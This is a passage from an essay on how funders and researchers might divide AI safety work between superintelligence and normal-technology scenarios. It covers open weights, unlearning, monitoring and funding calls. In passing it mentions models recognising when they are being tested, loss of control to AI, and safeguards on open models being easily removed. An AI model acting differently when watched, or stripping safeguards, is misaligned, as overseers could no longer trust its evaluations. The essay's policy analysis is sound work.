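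Other research has to take place sector by sector. Epic's sepsis tool looked accurate until researchers studied it in hospitals, and a hospital study would not show whether an AI tutor helps children learn. The Singapore Consensus suggests testing AI's effects on mental health with small trials that expand gradually, much as drug companies test medicines. It also cites a study by Dai and colleagues, which found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum almost six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem.

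Such research suits the decades that a normal technology takes to spread, but much of it would come too late if superintelligence arrived soon.

These agendas partly overlap. Critch worries about extinction, yet he gave accountability one of his highest scores and gave a low one to learning an individual user's preferences. He thinks a world full of AI systems, each loyal to its own user, could still become too complicated and competitive for people to control. The Singapore Consensus includes a similar risk, in which AI gradually gains economic, cultural and political influence. If people lose control this way, research on labour markets and institutions could matter as much as research on individual models.

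### Work that could help in one future and do harm in the other

Releasing a model's weights openly could help if AI is a normal technology but do harm if it becomes superintelligent. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It says that open models make safety research easier and reduce single points of failure, but warns that users can easily disable their external safeguards.

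Funders would do better to support research that shows whether openly releasing a particular model would be dangerous. Splitting their money evenly between people who promote open release and people who want to restrict it is a poor hedge, because the two groups' efforts may cancel out. Before a model's release, researchers can deliberately retrain it for harmful tasks to see what an attacker could achieve. The Singapore Consensus says such tests are uncommon.

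Another reason to wait for the test results is that a company can publish weights later but can't take them back. But waiting does harm if it leaves defenders without good tools that a few large companies keep for themselves.

Removing dangerous knowledge from models raises a similar conflict. Developers can filter a model's training text, or try to make a trained model "unlearn" part of what it knows. The Singapore Consensus cites work by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as methods applied after training did. The best unlearning methods can withstand only a few hundred steps of such retraining.

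The Singapore Consensus makes this research a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor class it as nonproliferation because it tries to keep a capability out of people's hands. They think nonproliferation weakens resilience, because defenders may also lose useful knowledge, and people who rely on the capability staying scarce may neglect other defences.

Suppose the research would do 6 units of good if AI becomes superintelligent and 2 units of harm if AI is a normal technology. If p is the probability of superintelligence, the expected value of the research is 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 25%. Even then, other research could be a better use of the money.

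The harm from filtering depends heavily on which knowledge developers remove. Someone protecting a computer network needs to know about software flaws as much as an attacker does, but few people need a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon. Narrow filters for weapons instructions could therefore be worthwhile on both views, while removing most knowledge of computer security could do a lot of harm if AI is a normal technology. On the superintelligence view, filtering would mainly stop people from misusing weaker models, because a system that could do advanced research might work out the missing knowledge itself.

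### Specialising or working on both futures

The field can prepare for both futures even if few researchers prepare for both. A person who divides their time between two kinds of research often achieves less in both. Suppose a mathematician could produce 8 units of theory or 3 of monitoring research in a year, and an engineer could produce 2 or 9. If both divide their time equally, together they produce 5 units of theory and 6 of monitoring research. If each does only what they are best at, they produce 8 units of theory and 9 of monitoring research.

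Dividing effort works only if people pay attention to what others are doing. If everyone assumes that somebody else is studying the less popular scenario, nobody will study it. Funders can notice such gaps more easily than researchers because they see many proposals at once.

Short deadlines are another argument for specialising, because someone who accepts Kokotajlo's forecast of superintelligence in 2027 has little time for work that might be useful eventually. But short deadlines also count against long theoretical projects, which are among the most specialised work. They favour work that could reduce the danger within months, including better monitoring of the agents that AI companies use for research. Forecasts also change, so a researcher who plans around a single date could easily choose the wrong project.

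One argument for general work is that people can use it now. A company that runs a monitor soon finds out which alerts are false, whereas a theorist may wait years to learn that an assumption about superintelligence is wrong.

General work can also make regulation easier. Critch argues that companies can resist a proposed rule by claiming nobody knows how to follow it. That claim is less convincing if researchers have published a method, or are one year from having one instead of ten. For example, if auditors can reliably find planted faults, a legislator can more reasonably require audits. Critch considers preparing to meet such requirements the most important thing a computer scientist can do to prevent extinction.

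Daniel Filan objected in the comments on Critch's post that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective. For example, established companies sometimes shape rules to keep competitors out. Researchers therefore have to judge whether a rule would be just and effective before they make it easier to pass.

Research that both camps want can also attract more allies. People who disagree about superintelligence can still campaign together for audits or incident reporting, and a broad coalition has a better chance of getting laws passed and persuading companies to cooperate. But a coalition may avoid the questions that divide its members, including whether to prepare for a halt to AI development.

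If these arguments are right, a funder with a large budget should support both general work that companies leave undone and specialised work for each future. Most individual researchers should give more weight to their own skills and to what the field lacks. A good theorist doesn't need to switch to monitoring just because monitoring is useful on both views.

### What researchers and funders have chosen

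The Singapore Consensus is a list of research priorities agreed on by a large group of contributors. The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. This addition brings it closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, but the new edition also gives more attention to signs of a possible loss of control, such as models recognising when they are being tested. The contributors did not agree on how to rank the priorities, so the list doesn't show how a funder should divide a budget.

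Surveys can provide a ranking of research areas. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate about 100 areas of reliability and security research for importance and tractability. Funders can use those ratings to find promising problems, but an area that scores well on both measures may still need little additional money.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes a range of scenarios that differ in how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe. If it is easy, the main remaining dangers will be misuse and social disruption. If it is hard but possible, research could make the difference between success and disaster. If nobody can do it in time, Anthropic said its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. It therefore chose a portfolio that included interpretability, scalable oversight, tests for dangerous behaviour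 and research on AI's effects on society.

Anthropic's 2026 work on the Jacobian lens and automated alignment research follows much the same pattern. But its portfolio is a poor guide for an outside funder, because Anthropic benefits commercially from much of this research and has access to its own models, while a foundation can support work that no AI company wants to do.

Large funding calls have also combined general and specialised research. In February 2025, the foundation Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, ranging from monitoring models' internal activity to new ideas for aligning a superintelligence. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that supports both theory and experiments. Neither was meant for research on labour or market concentration, so research that pays off only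 if AI is a normal technology needs other funding.

Funders could better judge a project's marginal value if they asked every applicant who else might do it and how soon. A year or two later, they could check whether anyone had done the projects they rejected. If companies had completed most of the rejected monitoring projects but none of the rejected audits, the next funding round should favour audits.
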